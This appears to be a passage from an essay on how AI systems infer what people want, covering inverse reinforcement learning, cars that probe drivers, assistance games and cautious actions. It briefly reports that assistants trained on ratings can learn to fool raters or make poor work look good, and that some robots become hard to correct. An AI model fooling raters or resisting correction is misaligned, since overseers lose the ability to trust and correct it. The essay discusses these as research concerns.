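The table would let a machine imitate the person perfectly, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine must distinguish their mistakes from the rest of their behavior. Suppose someone regularly steps into the road while reading their phone. An accurate model predicts this, but it doesn't show whether a helpful machine should make it easier to read while crossing or warn the person to look up. Researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but that can't help here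 because the predictions are already perfect. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair" in this approach.

Christiano considers inferring what users want a particularly promising line of research. He expects it to work in narrow domains where a simple model of error is roughly right, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly concludes that ambiguity and wrong behavioral models will always remain, except perhaps in very narrow domains. If so, success in traffic would be poor evidence that the method works for broader questions.

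Another objection is that preferences are the wrong thing to learn. Someone choosing between caring for a parent and taking a job abroad may have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. Christiano allows for something like this when he suggests that progress in cognitive science may show that the question of what a person wants wasn't well defined.

Preferences may also fail to cover what matters most to someone's welfare. Conitzer's *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* includes a story about humans aligned with ants, in which the humans build bridges for the colony and kill anteaters. When the ants start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, the humans don't know what to do, or even whether they should do anything, because they have adopted the ants' concerns, which don't extend to a problem that no ant understands. A defender of Russell's approach could reply that the ants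 would surely prefer to live, but this relies on what the ants would want if they understood more, which their behavior doesn't show.

### Acting to find out

A machine can act in a way that makes people with different intentions respond differently, rather than wait for informative behavior. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) developed this idea in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* for a car that has to infer whether another driver is attentive or distracted.

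The car keeps a belief *b*, which gives a probability to each possibility. The entropy H(b) measures how uncertain the belief is, from 1 bit when the two are equally likely to 0 when the car is sure. At each step the car receives the reward

H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) + λ × r

where *r* is its ordinary reward, for things like avoiding collisions, and λ sets how much that counts compared with learning. To choose a maneuver, the car predicts how an attentive driver and a distracted driver would each react to it. A maneuver is informative if the two predicted reactions differ.

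An invented example shows how much more a car can learn about a person's intention by slowing down. Suppose the person at the bus stop is equally likely to want to cross or to be waiting for a bus. If the approaching car keeps its speed, 20% of those who want to cross step out, as do 10% of those waiting. Watching for a step removes about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the person's intention on average. If the car slows down, 70% of those who want to cross step out, as do 5% of those waiting, and the same observation removes about 0.37 bits.

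Sadigh and colleagues tested their method with eight people in a driving simulator. Participants either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone. The automated car edged into the participant's lane, braked in front of them or crept into an intersection. Attentive drivers tended to slow down or leave more distance, and distracted drivers reacted less. The car identified the driver's state more accurately than a car that only watched. When it detected a distracted driver, it became more careful, for instance by backing out of the intersection.

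The direction of the result is plausible, but the evidence is probably weaker than the very small p-values suggest, because many measurements came from the same eight people. The method also needs a good model of each kind of driver. Sadigh and colleagues learned a general model from recorded driving and made the distracted-driver model by reducing the weight on avoiding collisions. The car's model included only two driver states, so a driver who failed to react for another reason would have looked distracted.

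Probing can also change what it measures. Sadigh and colleagues assumed that a driver's state stays fixed, but noted that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when a car tests them. They didn't ask whether people would accept being tested. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) makes influence part of the method. An automated car makes small movements of limited risk, and the other driver gives way because they think the car is committed to going first. This prevents both cars from waiting indefinitely, but an observer learns only that the driver yields under pressure and can't tell what they would have done otherwise.

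Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, raises the same concern about vehicles that can ask questions and explain their maneuvers, because such vehicles influence the behavior they observe. The problem is probably worse for values than for driving. A system that offered someone different ways to spend their evenings to find out what they enjoy might give them new tastes, then record these as tastes they already had.

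### Machines that stay uncertain about their user's reward

In an assistance game, the person knows that the machine is trying to help and can choose actions that inform it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined such a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as the human acts. Sharing the human's reward doesn't mean having the human's own desires, so a robot that learns that its owner wants coffee should make coffee for the owner, not want to drink it.

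In their main example, a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. In one case, a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51.

| The human makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

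If a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, someone working alone with θ at 0.49 would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. Someone who knows the robot is watching should give up that 0.02 and make one of each, to show that they value both items almost equally. The robot then makes 50 more of each, which brings the total value to 51. If the person makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, and the total is 92(1 − θ). One of each is therefore better than two staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, it is better than two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.55. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

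Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that people act as if they were alone, so it can infer the wrong goals when someone is trying to teach. In a simulated navigation task with 500 sets of rewards, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from those that simply earned the most reward. The demonstrators were simulated too, so the experiment doesn't show how well real people teach.

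*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a robot that ignores teaching can become impossible to correct. In the paper's example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the human going first. The human wants either a shape with both new blocks at the side or a shape with one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants the first shape must start at the side, while someone who wants the second can start in either place.

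Let *b* be the probability that the robot initially gives to the first shape. If it assumes that people who want the second shape start at the side half the time, then after seeing a block at the side it gives the first shape a probability of

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If *b* is 0.2, this is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. The human had no other useful move, and assuming that people are more rational doesn't raise the figure. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that the human chooses moves to make their goal clear. Someone who wanted the second shape would have started on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean that the human wants the first. The move then works like a cyclist's arm signal and takes the human no extra effort.

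This solution works only if each goal has its own signal and people use the signals. Suppose 20% of people want the first shape, and those who want the second don't signal and start at the side half the time. The robot that expects signals then builds the wrong shape for 40% of people, while the one that doesn't expect them is wrong for 20%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot is still easier to control, because people can get either shape once they know how to ask for it. That helps regular users, but not a stranger who doesn't know the convention.

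Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested assistance games in Minecraft, a building game. They trained an assistant to help a user build a house without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the user wanted. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the user will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan its own moves. If the user removes a block from a wall that is too high, the assistant can infer the intended height and remove the other extra blocks.

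Real players rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. This assistant also significantly reduced the number of blocks players had to place or break themselves. This is good evidence that a machine can be useful while still uncertain about a complicated goal.

Success depended on a realistic model of the user. Laidlaw and colleagues found that models that treated people as near-perfect maximizers of reward built much faster than real players and predicted their moves poorly. They got the best results by combining planning with imitation of recorded players. They also had an advantage that a general assistant would lack, because each player was building a house specified before the game began and the researchers could train the assistant on thousands of similar goals.

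Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over many turns, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. This would reward the assistant for asking useful questions and give it less reason to make poor work look good. But the written description of the task would serve as the reward function, so anything the user cared about that the description left out would not affect the reward.

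Assistance games also usually involve one person. When there are several, each may have a reason to mislead the machine about their preferences, as Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. For example, a pedestrian and a cyclist who both want to go first could both pretend to be in a great hurry. Fickinger and colleagues examine how far the sacrifice involved in pretending discourages people from doing it. Pretending to be in a hurry at a junction requires little sacrifice, so the deterrent would probably be weak there.

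A deeper assumption is that the machine really has the objective the game gives it. The mathematics describes how a machine would behave if its objective were for its user to get what they want. It doesn't show how to train a system to have this objective and keep it in unfamiliar situations.

### Asking

Asking people is often the easiest way to distinguish between explanations that fit the same behavior, as it would be for Ana and Ben. Starace and Soule suggest that conversation might also reveal the belief systems their networks missed. They cite studies that used social media posts to identify which of 16 personality types people had, with 74% to 83% accuracy, and contrast this with 40% to 55% in other work. But the lower figures come from a study that, according to its title, also used people's posts, so the comparison doesn't show that words reveal more than actions.

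Answering a question is also behavior, and interpreting the answer requires assumptions about how people answer. They may not know what they want, or they may say what sounds good. The wording also matters, as the experiment on predicting pedestrians' next moves showed. Laidlaw and colleagues note that an assistant trained on people's ratings can learn to fool the raters.

People can also give useful answers only about choices they understand. Conitzer compares an advanced AI system asking humans about its decisions to a person asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk first, but that doesn't help the person choose a country. The comparison is too pessimistic for many decisions because people, unlike dogs, can consult experts and ask for explanations. It applies better to decisions so complicated that people can judge them only by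 trusting the system's own explanation.

### When a cautious action is enough

A driver often doesn't need to know what a pedestrian wants. Let *p* be the probability that the pedestrian steps out, *C* the cost of a collision and *c* the cost of slowing down. If slowing prevents the collision, it is worthwhile whenever

p × C > c

If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a short delay, the driver should slow down whenever *p* is above 1 in 10,000. Two drivers who estimate *p* at 5% and 60% should therefore both slow down, and better inference would not change their decision.

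Caution works well here because slowing down does little harm whatever the pedestrian wants, and the driver can speed up again. Slowing down also gives the pedestrian time to show what they intend and, as in the bus stop example, a reason to do so. The same approach suits many requests to an AI assistant. If it's unclear which files someone wants to delete, the assistant can move them to a folder where the person can recover them.

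The drawbacks of caution grow when it becomes a general policy. According to *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, automated cars that treat other vehicles as moving obstacles and stay out of their way are physically safe, but "defensive and opaque". A pedestrian who sees a car hesitate may hesitate too, until neither moves. In *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017) simulated freeway lane changes to estimate how much a planner could gain from knowing more about other drivers. A planner that knew every driver's intentions and aggressiveness did significantly better than one that assumed all drivers were alike. Real cars can't have perfect knowledge, so the difference is an upper limit on how much inference could help.

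Sometimes every option could have serious drawbacks, depending on what people value. A council that can't tell whether residents want a street closed to cars may postpone the decision, but postponing keeps the cars there. It could close the street for a month and then ask again, which would cause some disruption but keep the choice reversible. It couldn't test a decision to demolish the houses along the street in this way.

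Even choosing a cautious action depends on values. Slowing for a pedestrian seems cautious because almost everyone agrees that a collision is far worse than a delay. People agree much less about whether to give a frail patient a treatment that may add a year of life but cause months of pain, so neither giving nor withholding it is clearly the cautious choice. A reader's comment on Christiano's post suggests that when someone's preferences are unclear, a machine should protect their ability to act for themselves. But hospital treatment may keep the patient alive to make later choices while taking away the choice to die at home, so the machine would still need information about which matters more to the patient.
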